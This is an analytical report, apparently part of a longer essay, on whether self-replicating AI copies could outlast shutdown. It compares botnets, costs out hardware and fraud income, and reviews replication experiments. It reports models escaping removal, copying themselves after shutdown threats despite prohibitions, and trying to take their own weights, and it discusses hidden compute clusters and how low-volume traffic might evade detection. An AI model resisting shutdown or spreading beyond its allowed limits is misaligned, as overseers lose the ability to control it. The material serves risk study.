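Machines can also remain vulnerable for many years. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (2026) describes a botnet, active since July 2026, that exploits flaws in routers and other equipment, including one flaw that has been in the public catalogue since 2007. Evooo1Bot also reuses code from Mirai, which one of its creators leaked in 2016. The FBI later identified all three creators, but by then anyone could build on their code, just as anyone can build on published weights.

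### Where the comparison with AI fails

Botnets can find hosts more easily than an AI could. The Kimwolf program that Unit 42 analysed takes up 1.7 megabytes. A model with a terabyte of weights is about 580,000 times larger, and a TV box couldn't run it. A botnet of 1.8 million such boxes could relay the AI's messages, but it would offer almost nowhere to run the model. Defenders would therefore have fewer machines to search and fewer owners to persuade.

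This advantage has limits. PoeLLM's victims include servers that run open-weight models, and Lumen warns that AI infrastructure attracts attackers partly because of its graphics chips. Personality self-replicators, such as a copied OpenClaw agent, don't need to move any weights.

In another respect, botnets are easier to deal with than AI copies might be. They mostly act only on commands from control servers, so cutting off those servers can make them nearly harmless even if every machine stays infected. Defenders neutralised Conficker this way while hundreds of thousands of machines still carried it. An AI copy with its own weights and a goal might go on working after it lost contact with all the others. Cutting off control servers, the method behind most successful takedowns, would do much less against such copies, and defenders would have to rely more on finding and cleaning individual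 machines, which is slow.

In all the outbreaks described here, the malware also depended on people to adapt it. People rewrote Conficker when the working group blocked its addresses, and gave Kimwolf its backup routes. After Conficker's developers gave up, it stopped changing, and defenders faced the same program for years. An AI that can write and test software might make such changes itself, and then arresting its original operator wouldn't stop it. Researchers have built AI-driven worms for experiments. Adapting can also go wrong, as when Kimwolf's operators lost 600,000 devices.

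The record may also understate what defenders could do. Botnets cost money and disrupt services, but governments have rarely thought them dangerous enough to justify disconnecting large numbers of customers or closing whole data centres. They might take these steps to stop an AI they believed could kill people. But they would have to recognise the danger early, and several of the botnets described here had infected a million machines or more before police acted against them.

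## Could copies find enough hardware and money to keep running?

An AI copy that carries its own weights needs far more memory and processing power than a botnet program, and someone must either pay for the machine or fail to notice what it is doing. Small models now need only modest hardware, which costs a hobbyist a little over $1,000. The strongest models still need hardware that few people own, although many could rent it.

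### What one running copy needs

The weights have to fit in memory. Their size in bytes is the number of parameters, which are the individual numbers in the file, times the bits per parameter, divided by 8. Developers often publish weights at 16 bits per parameter, and users compress them to 8 or 4 bits, usually with some loss of accuracy.

A model with 26 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 26 × 4 / 8 = 13 gigabytes (GB), which fits on many gaming graphics cards. Sending it over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 17 minutes. A model with 744 billion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 744 GB, more than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip, can hold together. Sending it over the same connection takes about 16.5 hours.

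Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, is larger still. Moonshot's own 4-bit release is about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Homelabber’s second-gen Optane build uses two RTX 3090s*.

| Parameters | Bits per parameter | File size | Time at 100 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 billion | 4 | 13 GB | 17 minutes |
| 744 billion | 8 | 744 GB | 16.5 hours |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 4 | 1,560 GB | 35 hours |

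These times vary a lot with the connection. Many home connections upload much more slowly than they download. One server could send the 744 GB file to another over a 10-gigabit link in about ten minutes. If the model is open-weight, the new machine can also download it from a public site.

Memory also has to hold the text the model is working on, and the processor has to read weights from memory for every token (a word or part of a word) the model generates. A dense model uses all its weights for each token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them, so it runs faster than a dense model of the same size, though it needs as much memory. Tom's Hardware's *Three 'e-waste' Nvidia V100s hit 100 tokens per second* describes a hobbyist who ran both kinds on three used data-centre cards. Qwen 3.6 35B, which uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters per token, generated about 100 tokens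 per second, while a dense model with 27 billion parameters generated 24. The hobbyist put the cost at $1,042, excluding memory, storage, a case and cooling.

Electricity is a smaller obstacle. Tom's Hardware's *Lawyer’s $9,450 private AI server of 12 used Nvidia V100s* describes a larger machine whose twelve cards draw up to 175 watts each, or 2.1 kilowatts in total, about as much as an electric kettle. At an assumed 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, running the cards at that power all day costs about $7.50.

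A copy could pay for its hardware or use somebody else's. A research worm by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues uses other people's hardware by running open-weight models on the machines it has taken over, so the owners supply the processors and the power. A personality self-replicator carries no model weights, so it needs only a cheap ordinary server, and its main expense is what the provider charges for each request to the model.

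A copy running on rented hardware has to keep paying for it, and will stop if the payments lapse, even if it installed itself perfectly. RepliBench, a set of replication tests by Black, Stickland and colleagues, treats obtaining resources and persisting on computers for long periods as separate skills from getting the weights out and installing them.

Money also limits how fast a population can grow. Suppose a copy runs on a $1,042 machine and earns $20 a day after expenses. It can buy a second machine after about 52 days, so the population doubles about every 52 days. Defenders could then shrink the population by keeping the average copy's lifetime below about 75 days, compared with 2.9 days for the population that doubled every two days. Renting machines avoids the purchase price and could make growth much faster, as long as the copies earn more than the rent.

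### METR's path from loose weights to a large population

The best-known analysis of the economics is *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), by Clymer, Wijk and Barnes of METR. Its scenario begins when a model's weights leave the developer's control through open release, theft, a leak or an AI's own action. Some copies then act without human direction, possibly because a person set them up to do so.

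These copies need an income. METR's main example is business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals impersonate an executive or supplier to persuade a company to send them money. METR estimated that if AI agents captured 5% of that market, they would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They could spend that money on computing power to run more copies, which could then earn more. METR found no decisive barrier to the agents multiplying until they could do roughly the work of thousands or even millions of people.

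The last step is avoiding shutdown. METR imagined many "stealth compute clusters", separate groups of computers that hide who controls them. After speaking with experts in relevant fields, it concluded that competent agents could probably keep most of them hidden from the authorities. Finding one cluster would not necessarily lead to the others, and each might require a new investigation in another country. The botnet cases support the point about borders, since American warrants had no force over Kimwolf's servers in Saint Petersburg. They are weaker evidence that an AI could hide as well as a skilled criminal. METR gave the threat lower priority than some others.

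The revenue figure looks somewhat high if it comes only from reported fraud. The FBI's complaint centre recorded about $2.8 billion in losses from business email compromise in 2024, and 5% of that is $140 million. The true total is larger because many victims don't report their losses and the FBI's figures mostly cover the United States. But the 5% share is an assumption, and the agents would have to win it from experienced human criminals while banks and companies improved their defences.

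At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour per H100, $140 million would rent about 6,400 of them for a year. The 744-billion-parameter model at 8 bits would fit comfortably on 16 H100s, so the population could run 400 instances of it. Data-centre chips process many requests together, so if each instance served 25 agents, the population could run 10,000 agents.

That falls within METR's "thousands". A million agents on the same terms would need a hundred times the revenue, or $14 billion a year, several times all the email fraud reported to the FBI. Smaller models would bring the cost down. Agents also can't be counted one for one as human-equivalents, because an agent might work around the clock and still be worse than a person at the jobs that bring in money. In this example, each agent has to earn about $38 a day to cover its share of the rent.

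### Which inputs have changed since 2024

Model efficiency has changed the most. When METR published its analysis, Meta's largest open-weight model was Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token. Kimi K3 has about seven times as many parameters but uses only 104 billion per token, about a quarter of Llama's number. A model can now need more memory while doing less work per token, which favours anyone with plenty of cheap, slow memory.

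One hobbyist ran a heavily compressed Kimi K3, at under 3 bits per parameter, on a home machine with two gaming graphics cards. The cards had room for only 5.5% of the 865 GB file, so the hobbyist kept most of it in ordinary memory and in Optane, a slower type. The machine generated 3.11 tokens per second, or about 270,000 a day. That is far too slow for a busy commercial service, but a program could still get work done at that speed if nobody was waiting for the results.

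The $9,450 server is faster, running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another mixture-of-experts model, at up to 184 tokens per second when writing code. Data centres have been replacing the type of card it uses for years, so a METR-style estimate that counts only new data-centre chips would leave these cards out.

Both machines needed a person to work on them, though. The builder of the $1,042 machine had to 3D-print an air duct for each card because the cards come without cooling, and the lawyer's server shut off once when he raised the power limit. An AI could hire people for this work, but each of them might talk to the police. Renting machines requires fewer people but leaves more records.

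The computing power of legitimate operators has grown too. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that the Colossus 2 data centre has 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and 440,000 GB300s. The 6,400 H100s from the fraud example would equal only about 1.2% of that number of chips, and a smaller share of the computing power, because the H100 is an older chip. METR's thousands of agents could therefore exist and still be a very small part of the world's AI activity. Such a population might be able to survive even if it could not compete with the companies that build AI.

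METR bases its judgement about law enforcement on anonymity and jurisdiction, which cheaper hardware affects only indirectly. If the hardware for a useful copy fits in a spare room, there are more places to hide it.

### Why splitting a model makes it slow

Copies without money would have to use whatever machines they could hijack, and many of those have too little memory to hold a whole model. Several of these machines could run one model together, with each storing some of its layers, which are the stages in the calculation that produces a token. The first machine works through its layers and sends the result to the second, and so on until the last machine produces the token.

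Each token depends on the one before it, so when a model is split across several machines, they must all finish their part of one token, in turn, before the next can start. If 15 machines in different homes share a model and each hand-off takes 50 milliseconds, the hand-offs alone take 0.75 seconds per token. That limits the model to about 1.3 tokens per second, even with infinitely fast processors. On a local network with 1-millisecond hand-offs, they take only 0.015 seconds per token.

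Splitting each layer across several machines makes this worse, because the machines have to exchange results within every layer. In a model with 60 layers and two exchanges per layer, a delay of 50 milliseconds per exchange totals 6 seconds per token. The lawyer's server avoids this problem by splitting each layer only between the four cards on one board, which share a fast link. The three boards hold different layers and exchange results much less often.

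A chain of machines can process several requests at once, with each machine working on a different one, as a factory line has several cars on it. This raises total output, but each request still takes as long as before. An agent that must read the result of one command before choosing the next therefore gains little, while a thousand agents working on separate tasks could gain a lot.

### Two million hijacked devices

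In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, written for Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) consider data-centre chips a valuable but not strictly necessary target for AI malware. To test cheap devices, they split Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model, across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Together, the boxes generated 0.39 tokens per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*.

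Anthropic then scaled this up to two million devices, the size of Kimwolf at its peak. In groups of 15, they could host about 133,000 instances of the model. Their total output would equal roughly 40 H100s, a figure that Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* describes as an upper limit.

At 0.39 tokens per second each, 133,000 instances would generate about 52,000 tokens per second. Dividing by 40 gives 1,300 tokens per second for each H100, which is plausible for a chip that handles many requests at once. One group of boxes would generate about 34,000 tokens a day, so the fleet would be a very large number of very slow agents.

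At the assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour, 40 H100s cost about $880,000 a year. The fraud income from METR's scenario, as recalculated above, would pay for 160 times as much computing power. A criminal who controlled two million devices could probably find a more profitable use for them, such as selling access to their internet connections, which is already a large part of Kimwolf's business. The fleet's main advantage for an AI would be that it is dispersed. Zhou and Freeman point out that such a replicator would have no central point to shut off.

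The estimate is generous in some ways. Anthropic measured the speed on a local network, but a real fleet would be spread over many homes. If the boxes work one after another and each hand-off takes 50 milliseconds, the rate drops from 0.39 to about 0.30 tokens per second. The boxes may also have had more memory than usual. Tom's Hardware says they had 4 GB each, which it calls a relative luxury in such cheap devices, while Centrum.cz gives a range of 1 to 4 GB. Boxes can also go offline when people switch off their televisions. If each box has a 5% chance of going offline on a given day and there are no spares, 54% of the groups will lose at least one member that day.

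In other ways the estimate may be too low. Anthropic notes that a real replicator could use other types of hardware and wouldn't need to put weights on every device it infected. A hijacked gaming computer could replace a whole group of boxes and run much faster.

Slow output also slows copying. Anthropic estimates that, at the speed of the boxes, Gemma would need 71 to 150 hours to set up a model on a new host, and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B 28 to 51 hours. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 agent-years even at the fastest of these speeds. That figure is correct but misleading, because the copies would share the work as they multiplied. Growing from one copy to 133,000 takes 17 doublings, or about four months if each doubling takes a week and nobody removes any copies. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices,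 Anthropic warns* (2026) likewise reports Anthropic's view that a slow network could keep growing if its devices infected enough others.

Better hardware would remove much of the delay. At 0.39 tokens per second, 71 to 150 hours is enough to write about 100,000 to 210,000 tokens. In the hobbyist's test, two of the used data-centre cards ran Gemma at over 70 tokens per second. If writing tokens accounts for most of the set-up time, those two cards could do the same work in about 24 to 50 minutes.

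Tom's Hardware also argues that distributing the weights and connecting the devices would create enough network traffic to be very easy to detect. That is less certain for small models. If a 13 GB model were split across 15 TV boxes, each would download less than 0.9 GB, about as much as it might use to show part of a film. The boxes might then pass only about 10 kilobytes per token from one to the next, although reading a 10,000-token document would bring that to 100 megabytes. An internet provider that looked only at volume might miss this traffic. Constant connections between TV boxes in unrelated homes would be a better sign.

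### Are there only a few places to search?

Some experts think hardware limits make the problem manageable. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes a security expert, Watkins, who says an AI as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not currently self-replicate because it would need too many resources. Experts also told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a company's monitored network would probably look suspicious.

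If the strongest models run only in large data centres, the authorities can start with a limited number of buildings instead of searching the world's computers. Each building has an owner, an electricity supply and a list of customers. A data centre can't move to another country quickly, and its operator can cut off a customer without needing the cooperation of thousands of households. According to Hardwareluxx, computing is concentrated this way partly because large models often don't fit on one chip or server and need many chips working together over fast networks.

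Hardwareluxx is writing about training, however, which takes far more computing power than running a trained model. A hypothetical model much larger than Kimi K3, with 10 trillion parameters at 8 bits each, would have 10 terabytes of weights, which would fit on 20 servers with eight H100s each. If the servers had to pass along 32 kilobytes for each token, ordinary links of 1 gigabyte per second could carry the data for about 30,000 tokens per second. The chips might often sit idle waiting for data, but the model would run. At $2.50 per chip-hour, renting all 160 chips would cost $9,600 a day, or about $3.5 million a year.

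A successful criminal group could afford to run even a very large model if it had the weights. It would still have to rent the chips, and a customer who wants 160 stands out more than one who wants eight. The argument from concentrated hardware is strongest for large models and for rented machines, where it depends on providers checking who their customers are. It is weak for the used graphics cards and gaming computers people already have at home, because nobody keeps a full list of them.

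The models that could complete Anthropic's simplified replication test were too large for cheap devices, and those small enough to fit could not complete it reliably. Zhou and Freeman project that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer will reach the required level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. But Tom's Hardware notes that this projection uses a general index of AI capability. A small model could match a larger one on that index and still be worse at the long series of steps that replication involves.

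There may also be a trade-off between staying hidden and earning money. A small model on a $1,042 machine is hard to find, but it might not do anything well enough to cover its costs. A stronger model could earn more, but it needs more chips and deals with more customers, banks and victims, any of whom might report it. Copies on hijacked devices avoid the bills but run very slowly.

Somebody may also try to sell hosting directly to AI agents. *personality self replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes Moltbunker, a project that promises agents a system outside any human's direct control. The post says the project is probably a cryptocurrency scam, but that a working version could plausibly appear within a year. Such a service would still run on physical machines with owners, so the authorities could still reach the hardware, though they would have to get through an extra layer.

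## What have experiments on AI replication shown?

In 2023, the agents that Kinniment and colleagues tested completed only the easiest steps towards replication. By May 2026, an open-weight model had copied itself across four machines on three continents from a single prompt. But researchers have made some part of the job easy in every experiment so far, and nobody has tested whether copies could last for weeks while defenders tried to remove them.

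### Copying on command

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai told two open-weight models to replicate themselves. Each model had a scaffold that let it run commands on a Linux computer. The model had to identify its own files, copy them, and start a second copy that would answer messages, on the same computer or a connected one. *AI se umí zduplikovat!*, a Czech article about the study on Živě.cz, gives success rates of 50% for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and 90% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. With ten trials per model, that means five and nine successes. In one case the AI concluded that its procedure wasn't working and restarted the computer to fix the problem, which switched it off.

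The group's second study, in March 2025, covered 32 AI systems and hundreds of trials. Eleven of the systems replicated themselves, including some with only 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer. Air and colleagues cite a success rate of 70% for one of them, Qwen2.5 32B.

The Fudan researchers also described a trial in which a new copy kept running after the original was terminated. This is about the smallest possible example of an AI surviving the loss of one copy. The new copy was still on hardware the researchers controlled, so they could have stopped it too by switching off that hardware.

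Critics objected that the task in the first study amounted to copying files. The agent needed about 30 steps, mostly writing short programs and typing commands, which language models already did well. It had permission to use the machine and didn't have to find or pay for another one. The test did not include earning money or buying computing power, which Kinniment and colleagues had included in their definition. But both models were well behind the best of their time, and they corrected some of their own errors.

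### Testing the parts separately

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built RepliBench to test the skills behind replication separately. The benchmark contains 86 tasks in 20 families. Black and colleagues first ran it on five frontier models and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, although the models succeeded on many of the component skills.

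Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families. This score counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, so it can hide a low success rate. If the attempts are independent, a model with a 7% chance of success on each attempt has about a 50% chance of solving the task at least once in ten. Nine failures could expose a single agent trying to stay unnoticed. A large population of copies could tolerate them more easily, since only one copy has to succeed.

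AISI's later account covers seven models. Black and colleagues found that the models did well at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating hosting firms' websites, but struggled to install themselves on the new machines and keep access to them. In one of the harder tests, an agent has to deploy a copy of itself on another machine in a network, and that copy then has to do the same.

Success rates on some component tasks rose from under 5% to over 60% between 2023 and 2025, according to AISI. The tasks were scored separately, and Black and colleagues do not claim that a model that passed all of them could replicate from start to finish. An AI that must complete five steps in a row, with a 60% chance of success at each, will complete all five in only about 8% of attempts unless it can retry failed steps.

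### Replicating while copies disappear

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is the only one of these studies that repeatedly removed copies while an agent worked. The researchers tested 21 model variants, most released between mid-2024 and mid-2025. Each agent ran as a service on a cluster managed with Kubernetes, software that keeps a set number of instances running. The researchers told the agent to keep the service available and warned it that the number of instances might fall, but they did not tell it to copy itself.

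An automated process then kept shrinking the group of instances the agent belonged to. Adding instances to that group didn't help, because the process removed them again. To complete the task, the agent had to create a separate group that the process didn't affect.

| Model | Launched at least one copy | Escaped to a separate group | Went beyond three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70% | 70% | 70% |
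| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 40% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 80% | 0% | 0% |

Eighteen of the 21 variants launched a copy in at least some runs, but only seven escaped. Qwen2.5 72B kept adding instances to the shrinking group, even as the new ones disappeared. Claude 3.7 Sonnet escaped most often, though in one run it mistook the old group's continuing decline for a sign that its escape had failed and created another group it didn't need. The laboratory doesn't give the number of runs, but every percentage is a multiple of ten, which would fit ten runs per variant, so differences of 10 or 20 points between models mean little.

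Some models from early 2025 could already recognise that a very limited removal method covered only their original group, and move to a new one. The new group was still in the same cluster, where a human administrator could have found it in a list and deleted it. Kubernetes did the copying from a stored image of the program, so the agent didn't have to move its weights or prepare a machine. An agent that launches far more copies than it needs, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did, would also be easier to notice.

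### From 6% to 81% in nine months

Air and colleagues, at the non-profit Palisade Research, tested the steps together in May 2026. An agent had to break into another machine, put a model and its scaffold there, and start the copy so that it answered requests. The researchers ran more than 1,000 experiments on six closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI and four open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The table covers the runs against the first target, excluding those in which the model refused the task.

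| Model | Weights it copied | Runs without refusal | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 0 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 85 | 0 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 12 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 47 | 9 (19%) |
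| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 25 | 0 (0%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 48 | 16 (33%) |

Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so the rise from 6% to 81% took nine months. With 36 runs per model, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 2–18% and 65–90%, so chance can't explain the rise. Casanova-Mazet, a security expert quoted by Live Science, describes the system itself as "a worm with a planner attached" but calls the rise the new part of the study.

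The researchers made the agent's task easier in several ways. They built the target applications themselves, each with one simple weakness and none of the defences a company would normally add. The prompt named the target, so the agent didn't have to search for it, and the target already had suitable graphics chips and enough disk space. Air and colleagues think finding such machines on the real internet would probably be the main bottleneck.

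O'Reilly, another security expert, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" when speaking to the Guardian, and Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* repeats the comparison. This is a fair objection to any claim that these models could break into well-defended machines, but it doesn't explain the improvement between models. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs, but it copied the weights in only eight and got a working copy in two. Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 runs, copied the weights in all of those, and got a working copy in 29. Opus 4.6 was better at moving a large model and making it run, which is ordinary system administration and doesn't depend on how weak the target was.

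O'Reilly also argued that moving such large files would be easy to notice. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B are about 119 GB and would take more than two and a half hours to transfer at 100 megabits per second. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine among machines used for AI work, which are also the machines most likely to have the chips a copy needs. A transfer would therefore stand out least where a copy could run best, although a defender there could still ask who had started it.

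### Weaker copies and refusals

The 81% figure measures how often agents installed a copy of Qwen, not of themselves. Users reach Claude and GPT models through an API, so the agents had no access to their own weights. After the first step, Qwen would do the copying, and it succeeds much less often than Opus 4.6.

In the researchers' tests, a working copy of Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of runs against a second target, and copies from that round succeeded in 6% of runs against a third set of targets. These rates also leave out refusals.

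A low success rate doesn't by itself stop a population of copies from growing, because a copy whose attempt fails can usually try again, but it does give defenders more time. At a 6% success rate, a copy needs about 17 attempts on average to produce one new copy, compared with three at 33% and just over one at 81%. If each attempt takes an hour, defenders could prevent growth at 6% by removing the average copy within 17 hours, but at 81% they would have only about an hour and a quarter.

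Refusals matter for the same reason. Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 of the 124 runs against the first target and 327 of the 421 against the third set. Counting refusals as failures lowers its success rate from 19% to 7% on the first target and from 6% to about 1% on the third set. Someone who wants to release a worm can get around the refusals, since they were inconsistent and anyone can train them out of an open-weight model. But if the copies kept their original training, any copy that refused to spread would produce no further copies.

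In one run, the researchers rented four machines from three hosting firms, one each in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on the first machine. The model copied its weights and scaffold to the second machine, passed on the prompt and started the copy. That copy did the same on the third machine, and the copy there did the same on the fourth. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, without human help. The researchers then ended the experiment.

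Nobody tried to stop the copies during that time. The paper describes one completed chain across rented machines and gives no success rate. In laboratory runs where the agents also had to launch the next step themselves, Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 2 of 32 runs and Qwen3.6-35B in 1 of 16. The four-machine chain therefore shows that such a chain is possible but doesn't show that it is reliable. The researchers had also arranged for the next machine to appear under the same name each time, so the agent never had to look for a target.

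Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade, told the Guardian that the world was rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. The experiments support the part of his warning about copying. They don't show a frontier model getting its own weights out of a data centre, and the open-weight models that did copy themselves were much less capable than the best closed ones.

### A worm that works out its own attacks

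In June 2026, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues described the research worm that runs open-weight models on the machines it has taken over, in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. The researchers, at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the company ServiceNow, deployed it on a test network of Linux and Windows machines and internet-connected devices. An AI agent devises a separate attack strategy for each machine the worm encounters.

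WannaCry depended on a weakness chosen in advance, so people could protect a machine by installing one update. Guan and colleagues argue that one update wouldn't stop their worm, because it could look for another weakness. In the earlier calculations, this would lower the chance that a single remedy works on every copy. The chance would still be above zero, because the copies would share a model and a scaffold, and a machine with no weakness the model can find would be safe from all of them.

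Where the model runs matters just as much. If every copy of such a worm sent its queries to a model on one shared graphics server, disconnecting that server would halt all the copies at once. A worm that runs the model on its victims' hardware has no single server that can be disconnected to stop it, but it needs victims whose hardware can run the model. It can spread through a camera or a thermostat, but these devices can't run the model themselves.

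### A large model spreading small ones

On 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in AI models, published their tests with cheap devices. The test in which 15 TV boxes together produced 0.39 tokens per second showed only that such devices can run a model. Two other tests examined replication.

The first involved setting up a model on unfamiliar hardware. According to Tom's Hardware, Qwen3.5-9B got a model running on eight of nine types, which included small Nvidia boards, Apple computers, a gaming PC and an AMD data-centre chip. Zhou and Freeman also let agents pass on notes about what had worked. With these notes, the success rate for setting up a model rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%.

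That second result gives some evidence for Bengio's idea that clones could share what they learn. Notes take up almost no space, so a new copy could inherit them along with the weights. They might also speed up replication. The estimates of 28 to 150 hours per new host assume that the model reasons through the set-up at the speed of the TV boxes. A copy that inherits a working script for the same type of device would have much less to write. But a defender could also learn to recognise a shared script.

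The other test examined whether models could spread across a network. The researchers set up eight virtual Android devices on Google's cloud and deliberately left a way in. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. The smaller ones could ask a larger model for help but didn't make useful requests. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models stronger than GLM-5.2 also managed it.

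GLM-5.2 was too large for the virtual devices, so instead of copying itself, it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller and older model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device. The researchers controlled that server and could have stopped the spread by switching it off, so this test still had a single off switch.

Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, an article for the technology site Engadget, quotes Bailey, who calls "self-replicating" a misnomer and the exploit trivial. Both points fit the network test, since installing a different, weaker model isn't self-replication and the way in was open from the start. "Self-replicating" fits the Palisade chain better, because Qwen3.6-27B transferred and started its own weights.

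Anthropic's researchers were more cautious than some of the headlines. They wrote "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator", as quoted in NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*, and said that agents were getting better at the individual steps. They expected a replicator on household devices to spread slowly, taking days to double in number.

Slow replication is a serious weakness, because a population shrinks if half of its copies disappear in less time than it takes to double. In the Mirai trial, which Zhou and Freeman cite as an example for defenders, the median infection lasted 26 hours under quarantine and 66 hours with no notification. If AI copies disappeared at a constant rate and had the same median lifetimes, quarantine would shrink even a population that doubled every 28 hours. A population that needed at least 71 hours to double, the lowest estimate for Gemma, would shrink without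 any notification.

That comparison is probably too favourable to the defenders. An AI copy saved on a device could survive the restart that removes Mirai, and the infections in the trial didn't disappear at a constant rate. Still, a replicator that takes days per host leaves defenders far more time than an ordinary worm, which can reach tens of thousands of vulnerable machines in minutes, according to Tom's Hardware.

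Tom's Hardware also mentions a hybrid design, in which ordinary code does the routine work and calls on an AI only when something unexpected happens. Such a worm might spread much faster than one that uses a model for every step. Anthropic's tests provide little evidence of how well this design would work, and they did not include real security controls.

### The projection for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman describe their end-of-2026 date for models with 30 billion parameters or fewer as a rough projection. They based it on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

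Reaching a score is different from spreading across real devices. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic expects small replicators that carry their own weights to follow soon after an AI reaches that score. Even then, somebody would have to release one or an AI would have to start replicating on its own, and it would face devices that their owners had not deliberately opened.

Palisade's results give some reason to take the date seriously. Qwen3.5-35B never completed the replication task, but its successor, with the same number of parameters, did so in 13% of runs. Qwen3.6-27B, which is under Anthropic's limit of 30 billion parameters, replicated in a third of its runs in May. This does not show that the projection has already come true, because the tests differ. Palisade's agent ran on a data-centre chip and moved to machines of the same kind, and a separate sub-agent handled the copying.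 A TV box has a small fraction of the memory and runs the model hundreds of times more slowly.

Bonifacic's article appeared on 31 October, two months before the deadline. In it, Canal says he would have guessed the summer of 2027. Bonifacic also points out that worms have spread without AI for decades, so the threat is less new than it may seem. It would not be surprising if a small model completed the whole sequence in a laboratory around the turn of the year. A lasting population on household devices is a much bigger step, and the projection doesn't give a date for it.

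### Would an AI try without being told?

In the Fudan trials with a direct command, the Palisade runs and the Anthropic network test, people gave the AI the goal of replicating. These tests measure ability, so they are most relevant to cases where a person deliberately releases an AI worm, and less relevant to an AI that spreads on its own initiative.

Evidence is mixed on whether AI models replicate on their own initiative. The Shanghai agents copied themselves without being told to, but they had orders to keep a service running, and adding copies is a normal way to do that. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, some models replicated in response to a threat of shutdown, even though their instructions prohibited it. Air and colleagues also cite a study of Claude 3 Opus. After training on documents saying it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, the model tried to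 take its own weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. The researchers designed those situations to provoke such behaviour.

AISI, by contrast, reports no spontaneous attempts at replication in its evaluations. This is reassuring about the models it tested, but less so about copies that people have altered, because removing a model's tendency to avoid replication takes far less effort than giving it the ability to replicate.

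### Links in the chain

An AI would have to complete a series of steps before one off switch could no longer stop it, and the evidence on those steps is very uneven.

| Link | Evidence by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Get hold of the weights | Shown for open-weight models; tested for closed models only in simplified set-ups |
| Find a suitable machine | Assumed; the researchers chose the targets |
| Get into it | Shown on deliberately weak machines |
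| Install and start a working copy | Shown on data-centre chips and on several kinds of smaller hardware |
| Have the copy repeat the process | Shown for three steps, with low success rates |
| Earn enough to pay for hardware | Assumed; tests cover only some of the skills involved |
| Survive active removal | Tested only against a simple automated process in one cluster |

Some links that look assumed may be closer to being demonstrated than the table suggests. Air and colleagues cite a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited real weaknesses and escaped its box. It did not copy any weights, so nobody has yet combined that level of skill with the replication steps. Combining them might also be harder than the separate tests suggest, because a model able to attack well-defended machines may be too large to run on most of the machines it reaches.

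Survival is the step that matters most to whether an off switch would work, and researchers know the least about it. Calculating regrowth requires both a doubling time and a removal rate. Experiments have roughly measured how long one replication takes when a target is ready. They have not measured how quickly people would find the copies, how many they would miss, or whether the survivors would adapt. The longest chain of replications without human help lasted less than three hours, and nobody was trying to stop it.

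A direct test of how long a population of AI copies lasts would need a sealed network with many kinds of machines, a team of defenders who don't know where the copies are, and several weeks. Until someone runs one, estimates depend on the record of botnets, which had people to repair and rewrite them.

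## If some copies could not be removed, how serious would that be?

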